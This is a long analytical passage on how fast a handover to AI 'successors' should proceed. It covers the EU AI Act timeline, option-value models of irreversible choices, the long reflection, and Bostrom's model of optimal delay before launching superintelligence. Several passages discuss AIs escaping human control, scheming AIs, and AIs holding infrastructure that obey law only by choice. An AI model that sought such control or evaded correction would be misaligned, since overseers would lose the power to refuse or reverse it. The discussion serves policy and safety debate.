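If a harm takes twenty years to appear, the whole handover will be over by then in the Short Case, but less than 7 per cent of it will have happened in the Long Case. The effect on children of growing up under courts and schools run by successors might be a harm of this kind. Starting the handover later is almost useless here, because until it begins, people can learn the effects of living with it only from trials.

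### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were, so software that marks exams would face stricter rules than a spam filter. This works for a product with one purpose but badly for a model that can mark exams, write spam and give medical advice. Such models reached the general public in late 2022, while the EU's legislators were still working on the text. According to the European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025), the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models to the proposal. The final version appeared in July 2024.

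The rules in the EU's AI Act were to take effect in stages. The strictest set, for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, was due to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies needed technical standards to show them how to comply, and in May 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026.

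EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules through a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The amendments did not roll back any rules already in force, and they added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people.

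| Date | The AI Act | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | GPT-3 |
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | |
| November 2022 | | GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | | GPT-4 |
| July 2024 | Act published | |
| February 2025 | First prohibitions apply | |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply, without fines | GPT-5 |
| July 2026 | High-risk rules postponed | |
| August 2026 | Enforcement begins | |
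| November 2026 | | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 in use |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses due | |
| August 2028 | Rules for AI in regulated products due | |

The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). Those fines became possible three years and eight months after ChatGPT appeared.

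Legislators deliberately included some of that time so that companies could prepare. They also added a whole chapter in response to a technology that surprised them, which would have been easier if AI had progressed more slowly. It is less clear that slower progress would have produced the standards any sooner, because the standards bodies missed two deadlines for work that the Commission had requested years earlier. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments did not address this problem and only gave Brussels more time. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could make the same complaint about the delay.

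### Overtaken in 2026

Scientists use the online archive arXiv to share papers before journals have reviewed them. In 2026, as AI made papers easier to write, arXiv limited how many each person may submit. Such a limit stops a few people from flooding the archive, but it does little if many people each submit one or two papers.

New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the block a few months later. American schools had years to adapt to generative AI, but in 2026 some districts were again banning students from using it.

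No child has yet gone all the way through school with AI tools, so schools face the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a new technology's effects are hard to predict. The second half, that a technology is hard to control once it is widely used, is starting to apply because many pupils already use the tools at home. A moratorium could help if researchers and teachers use it to run good trials. Otherwise, districts will face the same choice later, with more pupils dependent on AI.

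### How much change a society can absorb

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI research effort could grow about twenty-five-fold a year. AI's faster growth makes little difference while AI contributes only a small share of the total. But if humans and AI each contribute one unit, then a year later humans contribute about 1.04 and AI contributes 25, so the total has risen thirteenfold. Progress would rise by less, because some research depends on slow experiments.

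To show what rapid technological change could do to institutions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People still think and talk at their normal speed. If they also sped up tenfold, nothing would change, as in the fast-forward simulation that Panickssery discusses. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

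They don't conclude that fast progress is worse overall. One of their proposals is to start the acceleration *earlier*, so that it lasts longer and its fastest years are less extreme. This separates the two main meanings of "slower", so someone who wants a long transition could have a reason to oppose a pause.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast this happens. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that in fields where mistakes can be deadly, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. If so, a transition as fast as the Short Case is unlikely, because courts and governments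 couldn't hand over their work in ten years even if they wanted to.

Both views can be right about different kinds of change. A hospital can decide when to let AI read its scans, so a cautious hospital can adopt it slowly. The staff of arXiv had no such choice, because the people submitting papers adopted AI themselves. An institution's slowness therefore protects it only from changes that need its cooperation. Competition can weaken even this protection, as *Gradual Disempowerment* argues about firms that automate because their rivals do.

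In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner discusses the threat of criminals or terrorists using AI to attack power grids or make biological weapons. A dangerous capability first appears in a few very expensive models, then becomes cheap enough for almost anyone. Toner calls the time in between an *adaptation buffer*, and wants governments and companies to use it to strengthen their defences, for instance by training the people who run power grids and stockpiling protective equipment.

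The length of the buffer depends on how quickly costs fall. If a model costs $C$ to train at first and the cost falls by a factor of $k$ each year, someone with a budget of $c$ can afford it after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/c)}{\ln k}$$

years. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and note that two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. At this rate a model that starts at $4.6 million comes within reach of someone with $46,000 after four years. If costs fell tenfold every year, it would take two.

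Delaying the most advanced models therefore moves the buffer to a later date but doesn't lengthen it unless the delay also slows the fall in costs. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner and temporarily holding back their public release. But she warns that this may not be enough if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she is less hopeful that it would help against AI systems that escape human control.

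Bernardi and colleagues take a similar approach to a wider range of harms. They define *adaptation* as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given what it can do and how widely people use it. Adaptation is a cycle of three steps: identify the risks, choose responses, then carry them out and measure the results. Societies often manage the first two steps but not the third. On this account, the speed of a transition matters only relative to how quickly a society can complete the cycle. If people could complete it ten times faster, they could cope with a transition ten times shorter, and this reason for wanting more time would be much weaker.

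### Wasted time, crises and faster government

Bernardi and colleagues mention smoking as a case where society took decades to act on what it knew. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians recommended restrictions on tobacco advertising and on smoking in public places. England banned smoking in enclosed public places and workplaces in 2007.

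The pacing problem can't explain this delay, because cigarettes changed little between 1950 and 2007. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why people may fail to adopt measures that would work: too few people understand them, institutions lack the capacity to carry them out, or countries fail to coordinate. The history of smoking suggests a fourth reason, that somebody profits from the delay. Tobacco companies spent much of that period casting doubt on the evidence. In a slow handover to AI successors, the firms selling the successors' services would have the same motive and perhaps much more money.

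A fixed deadline may matter more than a long warning. Programmers had known since at least the 1970s that many computers would misread the year 2000, but most organisations left the work until the late 1990s. They finished the essential repairs because nobody could postpone the date. Sceptics point out that countries which did much less also had few failures, so some of the repairs may have been unnecessary, but the deadline did get people to act. European legislators, by contrast, postponed the date for their rules on high-risk AI systems.

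Crises can speed up reform too. US Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, but his bill to regulate it more strictly made little progress. In July 1962 newspapers reported that an official had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market while it was causing severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Three months later the President signed a law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. Someone might infer that a fast, disruptive transition would produce better institutions than a slow, comfortable one.

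But Congress could act quickly because Kefauver and his staff had spent years preparing the bill that the crisis gave lawmakers the will to pass. The children had also suffered terrible harm by then, and lawmakers still had the power to respond, which people might not have after handing their institutions to successors. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a safer approach than waiting for a crisis. They suggest agreeing in advance on an event that will count as the alarm, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers.

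AI might also make governments faster. It could draft laws, predict their effects and help rival countries find agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters can't easily use the best models available to the public, and recommend changing this. The AI Act gives a rough idea of the possible gain. It took about 39 months from proposal to publication, and another 25 until most of its rules applied. If AI had made the first stage ten times faster but hadn't changed the second, the total would have fallen from 64 months to about 29, making the whole process roughly twice as fast.

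Companies, campaigners and national governments also had some of those 39 months to object. A legislature could keep up with almost any pace by letting AI systems weigh the objections and settle the text, but it would be handing over part of the work it was supposed to protect. Using AI is safer for routine tasks, such as checking a bill for contradictions, than for deciding whose interests should give way.

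### From "institutions need time" to "slower is better"

The claim that institutions need time doesn't by itself show that a slower transition is better. One missing premise is that people will use the time. Suppose an institution needs $a$ years of real work to adapt, and people do that work in a fraction $u$ of the years available. They finish before the handover does only if

$$uT \geq a$$

If the work takes fifteen years, the Short Case is too short even if people use all the available time, whereas in the Long Case they can waste 95 per cent of the time and still finish. This is a strong argument for a longer transition if $u$ is small but reliable. But no duration is long enough if $u$ is zero, and a larger $T$ helps less if a distant deadline makes people put things off.

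The argument also depends on the institutions being worth preserving. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. The next year it told local authorities to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", partly to allow for administrative difficulties. Many southern officials used the time to resist, and in the 1963–64 school year only about 1 per cent of Black children in the South attended school with white children. The delay prolonged the injustice to Black children, who would have been better off if the schools had desegregated too fast for officials to obstruct the change.

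Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions provide stability in a turbulent period but need serious reform. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. As an example, they cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. They think drug trials are worth protecting for the reliable knowledge they give about whether a medicine is safe and effective. If a quicker method gave the same knowledge, there would be no good reason to keep the old one.

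The same test applies to courts and governments during a replacement. People value these institutions in large part because they protect people and answer to them, and people will need this until the last human dies. In the Short Case, humans would have ten years to build protections that then had to last for a century, under successors who might have little reason to maintain them. In the Long Case, humans could first test each protection in a few courts or offices and correct it while they still ran most of the others.

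## Decision models of irreversible choices

People can correct a mistake only while they still have a choice, and economists have worked out what keeping that choice is worth. In an early example, a government can preserve a forest or clear it for farming. It knows roughly what the crops would earn, but won't know for some years what the forest is worth. If it preserves the forest now, it can still clear it later, but if it clears the forest now, anything it learns about the forest's value will come too late to use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this gives preservation an extra value, which an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

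Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this option value as

$$E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\}$$

Here $\theta$ is what people don't yet know, $B_2(0,\theta)$ is the later benefit of keeping the forest, $B_2(1,\theta)$ is the later benefit of farming the land, and $E$ is an average over the possible values of $\theta$. In the first term people learn $\theta$ before choosing, while in the second they choose by comparing the average benefits. The difference can't be negative, because people who learn $\theta$ can still make the choice they would have made without knowing it.

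Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) extends the idea to any investment a firm can't undo. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices before deciding, and should count that loss as part of the factory's cost. The loss can be so large that, in simulations by McDonald and Siegel, it was sometimes best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost.

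### A worked example

Suppose transforming humanity would be worth +100 if it went well, which has a probability of 0.6, and −100 if it went badly, which has a probability of 0.4. Staying as we are counts as 0. Acting now is worth

$$0.6(100) + 0.4(-100) = 20$$

Now suppose that waiting would reveal which it is, at a cost of $c$. People would go ahead if the news was good and refuse if it was bad, so waiting is worth

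$$0.6(100) + 0.4(0) - c = 60 - c$$

Waiting is better when the loss it causes, $c$, is less than 40, the expected value of a 40 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 100. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives a matching rule for firms, which should go ahead with an investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of what they would learn by waiting.

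*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) explains the difference between economists' two measures of option value. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning to someone who is already waiting, which is 40 here. Dixit and Pindyck's measure subtracts the cost of waiting, giving $40 - c$. Anyone who uses the first measure to argue for delay must still subtract that cost.

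If waiting reveals nothing, it is worth only $20 - c$, so people should act at once. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve. The option value of delaying replacement therefore depends on what people hope to find out. Years of observation could show whether artificial successors keep their promises, but might never show whether they are conscious.

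Waiting usually gives only a partial answer. Suppose it gives a verdict that is right with probability $q$, whether the truth is good or bad. Following the verdict has an expected value of $100q - 40$, before subtracting $c$. At 80 per cent accuracy this is 40, compared with 20 for acting now, so the verdict is worth waiting for if $c$ is under 20. At 60 per cent it is 20, the same as acting now, and people would do better to ignore any less reliable verdict. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, gives a similar example about passing resources to later generations. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of using them well should sacrifice up to a fifth of the value at stake to pass them to someone with an 80 per cent chance.

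People seem to reason roughly this way about money. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found that participants who expected more information before a later decision started with more reversible positions.

### Losing the power to refuse

The example assumes that people who learn the answer can act on it, which is what the boiling-frog worry calls into question. Let $r$ be the probability that gradual change has removed the power to refuse by the time the answer is known. The transformation then goes ahead whatever people have learned, and they can expect the same 20 as if they had acted at once. Waiting is now worth

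$$60(1-r) + 20r - c = 60 - 40r - c$$

and it beats acting now only when

$$c < 40(1-r)$$

If people have an even chance of losing the power to refuse, the highest cost they should accept for waiting falls from 40 to 20. If they are certain to lose it, they should accept no cost. The loss described by the boiling-frog worry can therefore cancel the whole advantage of slow change, but it can't make slow change worse than fast change by more than the cost $c$. To show that slow change is more dangerous, a critic would also need to argue that it makes a bad endpoint more likely.

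Averaging $r$ over the good and bad cases can mislead, because losing the power to refuse does no harm if the transformation is good. Suppose people would lose that power with probability 0.1 in the good case and 0.8 in the bad one, perhaps because successors who would treat them well would also leave them free to refuse. If we use the overall probability of 0.38, waiting appears to be worth up to about 25. The correct limit is 8, because only the bad-case probability of 0.8 matters.

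*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a passage in which Lukas Gloor makes a similar criticism of arguments from option value. Some people say that if humanity survives, wiser descendants can decide whether it should spread through space, even if they conclude that preventing suffering matters most. Gloor replies that this chance to decide later is least needed as a safeguard in a future run by careful, compassionate people. Gloor expects most of the suffering to come from futures in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. Gloor still thinks option value counts for something, but much less than its supporters claim.

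### When waiting is irreversible

Waiting can also close off a choice. In the OECD's example of climate change, money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but warming that occurs during a delay is also impossible to reverse. If a transition is delayed, people who die in the meantime permanently lose any benefit it might have brought them. A rival could also act first, or an international agreement that made a safe transition possible could collapse.

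If the chance to transform disappears during the wait with probability $w$, and people otherwise keep the power to refuse, waiting is worth $60(1-w) - c$. It wins only when

$$c < 40 - 60w$$

so above a probability of two-thirds it isn't worth waiting even if waiting is free. In this example, losing the chance to say yes is a bigger loss than losing the chance to say no, because the transformation is more likely to be good than bad. Someone who thought a bad outcome more likely would reverse that ranking.

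Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, reaches a related result for policies that can vary in size. People should start with a smaller policy if they might be unable to scale it back later, and a larger one if they might be unable to scale it up. When both are possible, the best starting size could rise or fall, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to hold back.

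### A pause and a long transition

A pause before an irreversible step preserves the full option to refuse it, whereas a long transition made of irreversible steps gradually uses that option up. Suppose people don't know whether life under the successors will turn out well, and each part of the handover permanently brings a proportionate share of the eventual gain or loss. If people find out when a share $s$ of the handover is complete, they can refuse only the rest, so learning is worth $40(1-s)$ rather than the 40 it would be worth before the handover starts.

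Like the harms in Collingridge's dilemma, the answer might appear after a fixed time or only once the change has spread far enough. The table uses twenty years of research for the first case and the halfway point of the transition for the second. It shows how much the answer is worth in each case, compared with committing to the whole transition from the start.

| | Answer takes 20 years | Answer comes at the halfway point |
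|---|---|---|
| Short Case | 0 | 20 |
| Long Case | 37 | 20 |
| Pause before the first step | 40 | 0 |

A pause is most useful when research can supply the answer, but it is useless when people can learn only from experience, because it prevents that experience. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier studies this second situation using the release of genetically modified organisms, and shows that the usual reason for avoiding irreversible commitments can disappear. A small trial often avoids this problem. If a few towns tried courts run by successors, people could learn a good deal and still refuse almost every other change.

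Treating the steps as equal is also too simple, because people can undo some more easily than others. In the Short Case, humans could in principle start having children again at any time in the first several decades after births stop. They might find it much harder to take back the courts and the army. If so, the best place to pause is before the handover of institutions, even though the end of births looks more final.

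### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for a pause is the *long reflection*, which the philosopher William MacAskill described in interviews in 2018 and Toby Ord developed in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reduce its risk of extinction almost to zero. It would then put off irreversible steps, such as settling other galaxies, while it worked out what kind of future would be best. In the interviews that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and compares this to someone thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. The debate would take 0.1 per cent of the time available if humanity has Sagan's ten million years. Ord suggests a reflection of centuries or more, during which he expects life and most kinds of progress to continue, much as they did in the Renaissance.

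Ord proposes that societies delay their ability to choose irreversible options, or require a large supermajority for them, to avoid *lock-in*, in which values or powers become fixed for good. He would apply this even to deliberate human extinction, in case people one day realise it would be for the best. Such a rule would still allow humanity to be replaced, but a bare majority could not impose replacement on everyone else.

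MacAskill describes a view he calls Value Lock-In, on which a coming technology, most likely AI, will let the people alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. In his essay, he doubts that people today live at such a time. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that any given person is among the million most influential is one in a hundred million, and he considers the informal arguments about AI far too weak to overcome those odds. This low probability is a good reason to distrust the feeling that everything depends on us. But direct evidence about AI can outweigh it, and by 2025 MacAskill himself expected AI to speed up progress enormously.

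Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, thinks the pause could itself cause lock-in. Many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

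In a forum discussion, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one reader suggests forbidding only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Another objects that perhaps nothing short of total extinction is irreversible if people ignore how hard reversal would be. This objection is less damaging for a transition that ends in replacement, because human extinction is the step at issue, and a rule against that alone would leave most of ordinary life untouched. But such a rule would not stop people from losing control of their institutions beforehand. A third reader doubts that anyone could enforce a pause against strong self-interest. Governments could hardly fund research on Alzheimer's disease while banning any treatment that let people live past 120.

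A long pause might also make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that trade, engineering and even war punish bad ideas, and that without economic growth people would fight over shares, partly through moral argument. It cites Japan's centuries of isolation as a period without any great advance that its author knows of, though the mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out determinants there in 1683, about a decade before Leibniz. The worry is more serious for a complete halt to growth than for Ord's version, but it means that $q$, the reliability of the verdict, could fall as the wait gets longer.

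*For A Deep Reflection* (2026), a post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a quicker version in which AI does most of the thinking and might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. That would make $c$ much smaller. One reader replies that any step of reasoning may be wrong, so people who reason for too long without checking their conclusions against the world are likely to go wrong. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, a chain of a hundred steps is sound only about 37 per cent of the time. Faster thinking doesn't solve this, because some of the evidence would still take just as long to arrive.

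### Handing the decision to AI

In 2018 MacAskill considered simply telling obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it, and called this "quite a reckless thing to do". He preferred to have AIs supply arguments while people made the judgements, or at least to transfer decisions gradually, perhaps over a very long time. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends a plan much closer to the one MacAskill rejected.

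The essay argues that AIs could become more virtuous than people, better at hard decisions and much faster. Past societies made terrible moral mistakes, and ours is probably making some too. If humans stay in charge, they may ignore good advice, the way many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. The handover should happen only once there is strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. They should also have stable preferences, be good at philosophy, have a record of sound decisions on less important matters, and be willing to change their values for good reasons.

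Bentham's Bulldog argues that rapid technological progress will force people to make many difficult decisions quickly, and that some threats may develop faster than any human could respond. Keeping a human in the loop would then be like letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. This is a strong argument for letting AI defend a power grid from an attack that takes seconds. It is weaker for decisions such as whether humans should stop having children, which are urgent only if someone has made them urgent. The argument also assumes a fast pace. If people can slow the change, they can make such decisions manageable for humans without first giving up control.

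The obvious objection to handing power to AIs is that it could lock in their values. Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving power with humans could also be irreversible, and that humans have kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods. On this view, human power that might pass to AIs isn't obviously safer than AI power that might pass back to humans. Which is safer depends on which group is more likely to give up power. If a society keeps control for ten more years, it will make worse decisions during that time but can usually still hand over control afterwards. After a handover, it can regain control only if the AIs cooperate.

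The essay therefore recommends a legal process for taking control back, at least if the handover comes early. A reader posted an AI-written critique on Forethought's website, which calls such reversibility illusory because AIs far more intelligent than humans and in control of the infrastructure would obey the law only if they chose to. In a later Forethought podcast, Bentham's Bulldog and the researcher Fin Moorhouse discussed whether people should want a way back at all, or should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens.

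Another commenter on Forethought's site worries about whoever controls the AIs, because states and companies can rewrite an AI's mind in a way they can't rewrite a person's. Owners could mass-produce voters if digital minds had the vote, and anyone who captured the ruling AIs would capture every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs controlled by a corporation wouldn't count as virtuous, so the conditions for a handover wouldn't be met. The commenter answers that a company could build virtuous AIs to win people's trust and seize control of them later. The commenter's point is stronger, because the conditions apply at the handover and the danger lasts as long as the arrangement does. Even a 1 per cent risk of capture each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century, roughly how long humans survive after the handover in the Short Case.

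The AI-written critique also questions how people could confirm that an AI has better moral judgement than they do, since they would need to know the right answers to check the AI's. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that philosophical answers are generally impossible to verify, but still thinks it reasonably likely that AIs can become good at philosophy. One proposal is to train AIs in different ways and see whether they reach the same conclusions. Agreement would be some evidence that the conclusions were right, though much less if the AIs had learned from similar data and shared the same blind spots. In the worked example, this would mean relying on a verdict without knowing $q$.

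Bentham's Bulldog expects that even a gradual handover will include some definite decisions, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system. These decisions are natural points to pause. A society could let AIs run companies and advise ministers for decades, watch how they behaved, and still refuse to give them that control. But if *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, people could lose their economic and political leverage during those decades and might be unable to refuse by the time that decision came up.

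## Decision models of what delay costs

The models of irreversible choice use a single letter, $c$, for everything lost by waiting. If a transition would bring medicine that could end ageing and most disease, much of that loss is the deaths that occur before the medicine arrives.

According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could cure diseases and restore old bodies to youth. The World Health Organization attributes roughly three-quarters of deaths to chronic conditions such as heart disease and cancer, and such medicine could prevent most of these deaths. It would do less about murder, war and accidents, or about children who die of malaria or diarrhoea because existing treatments don't reach them.

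Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400. In a population of 8.2 billion, about 16,000 people would still die each day, and a year's delay would mean some 56 million more deaths than at that lower rate. Slow clinical trials don't reduce this number, because if testing and distribution take twenty years whenever they begin, starting a year later still adds a year at the higher death rate. The number would be smaller if ordinary medicine made some of the same advances in the meantime.

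Delay also prolongs dementia, chronic pain and depression, and perhaps the suffering of the more than 80 billion land animals people slaughter for food each year. Help for animals is less certain than cures for people, because it depends on whether anyone chooses to use the technology that way.

### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which some critics of AI use. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk keeps adding up. The patient might also gain by waiting for a more skilful surgeon.

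Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. On average they have about 40 years left, and at a yearly risk of 1 in 1,400 they could expect 1,400. If launching superintelligence would kill everyone with probability $x$, it raises their life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The general condition is

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

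Here $m_0$ is the yearly risk of death before the launch and $m_1$ the yearly risk after a successful one, while $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the quality of a year of life before and after. The 97 per cent threshold comes from setting $m_0 = 1/40$, $m_1 = 1/1400$ and $q_0 = q_1$. If life afterwards were twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives and made life no better, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

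The threshold comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it doesn't mean that people should accept a 97 per cent risk they could reduce by waiting. It also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. If the bad outcome were instead 1,400 years of servitude, as bad as the hoped-for life is good, the highest acceptable risk would be just under 49 per cent.

### How long to wait

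Bostrom's next model allows the risk to fall as researchers make AI safer. If it starts at $p_0$ and shrinks by a fraction $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it is

$$P(t) = p_0\,e^{-rt}, \qquad r = -\ln(1-g)$$

The remaining years that a person can expect if the launch comes at time $t$ are

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\,\big(1-P(t)\big)\,\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is ordinary life before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. At the best moment, waiting a little longer neither raises nor lowers the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives

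$$m_1 + rP = m_0(1-P)$$

The left side is the gain from waiting, which consists of a little more ordinary life and a safer launch. The right side is the loss from deaths among people who would have benefited. Solving for the risk at which to launch, and then for the time, gives

$$P^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0}{P^*}$$

which agrees with the formula in Bostrom's appendix. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and shrinks by 10 per cent a year. Then $r$ is about 0.105, and the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent, after about 9.4 years. The table shows why, in years of expected life per person for each further year of waiting.

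| | At the start | After 9.4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a safer launch | 74 | 27.5 |
| Gain in ordinary life | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from deaths before the launch | 17.5 | 28.5 |

About 21 per cent of people die during the wait. Even so, each person's chance of reaching the long life rises from 50 to 64 per cent.

The best wait depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. With the same 50 per cent starting risk, the formula gives these results.

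| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Waiting achieves little if safety research hardly helps, and people die in the meantime. If the research works very fast, the wait can be short. The 97 per cent threshold is the value of $P^*$ when $r$ is zero, meaning that waiting brings no extra safety.

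One of Bostrom's assumptions overstates how many people would die during a short wait. He assumes a yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent, which would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the actual 62 million. The rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. With the actual rate of about 0.75 per cent, the best wait in the example is about twenty years and the risk at launch is 6 per cent. Today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, so the best wait for these inputs is probably between nine and twenty years.

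### Impatience, better lives and the worse off

People often care less about benefits in the distant future. If they discount each future year by 3 per cent, the distant centuries of extra life lose most of their value while the risk of dying soon keeps nearly all of its weight, and the best wait in the example rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, because impatient people want to reach the better life sooner. Even if the later life were infinitely good, the best wait would still be about 3.6 years, because waiting that long makes people more likely to reach it. Bostrom also considers people for whom the thousandth extra year matters less than the tenth, and finds that they should wait somewhat longer.

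The average combines people whose interests conflict. With the same inputs, someone who can expect nine more years should want an immediate launch even at 50 per cent risk, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait about thirteen years. Sick and poor people also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore argues that anyone who gives priority to the worse off should favour an earlier launch than the average implies.

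One might object that the old have already had their share of life, and that dying at thirty is a misfortune in a way that dying at ninety is not, so the young, who gain from delay, have the stronger claim. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age seem less valuable now mainly because old people are so often ill and lonely, which the new medicine would change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

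### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's advice to go fast and then pause comes from a version of the model in which the pace of safety research changes. Before researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, they can study only weaker ones. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it in their work, so the risk falls very quickly for some weeks or months. Progress then slows as they run out of easy problems. Waiting therefore reduces risk the most just after the system exists, and in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best plan is to pause then for a few months or years. If developers can also choose how fast to get to that point, hurrying is often best.

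If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the best launch date depends on the results. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. They must also be willing to act on a bad result, which may be hard when they are competing commercially.

Bostrom does not present this as a policy recommendation, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Research could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. A pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it, if people keep extending it by a little at a time.

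### Counting future generations

The answer changes greatly if possible future lives count too. Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses the potential for at least ten trillion human lives. But the chance of reaching that future still matters far more than the date, as in Ord's arithmetic, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, which is 1 per cent of that time.

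Nobody would need to wait that long in practice, because other dangers accumulate. If the AI risk again starts at 50 per cent and shrinks by 10 per cent a year, but there is also a 0.1 per cent chance each year that something else wipes out humanity first, survival is most likely with a wait of about 38 years. By then the AI risk is just under 1 per cent. At Bostrom's death rate, about 61 per cent of people now alive would die during that wait, compared with 21 per cent during the wait that is best for them.

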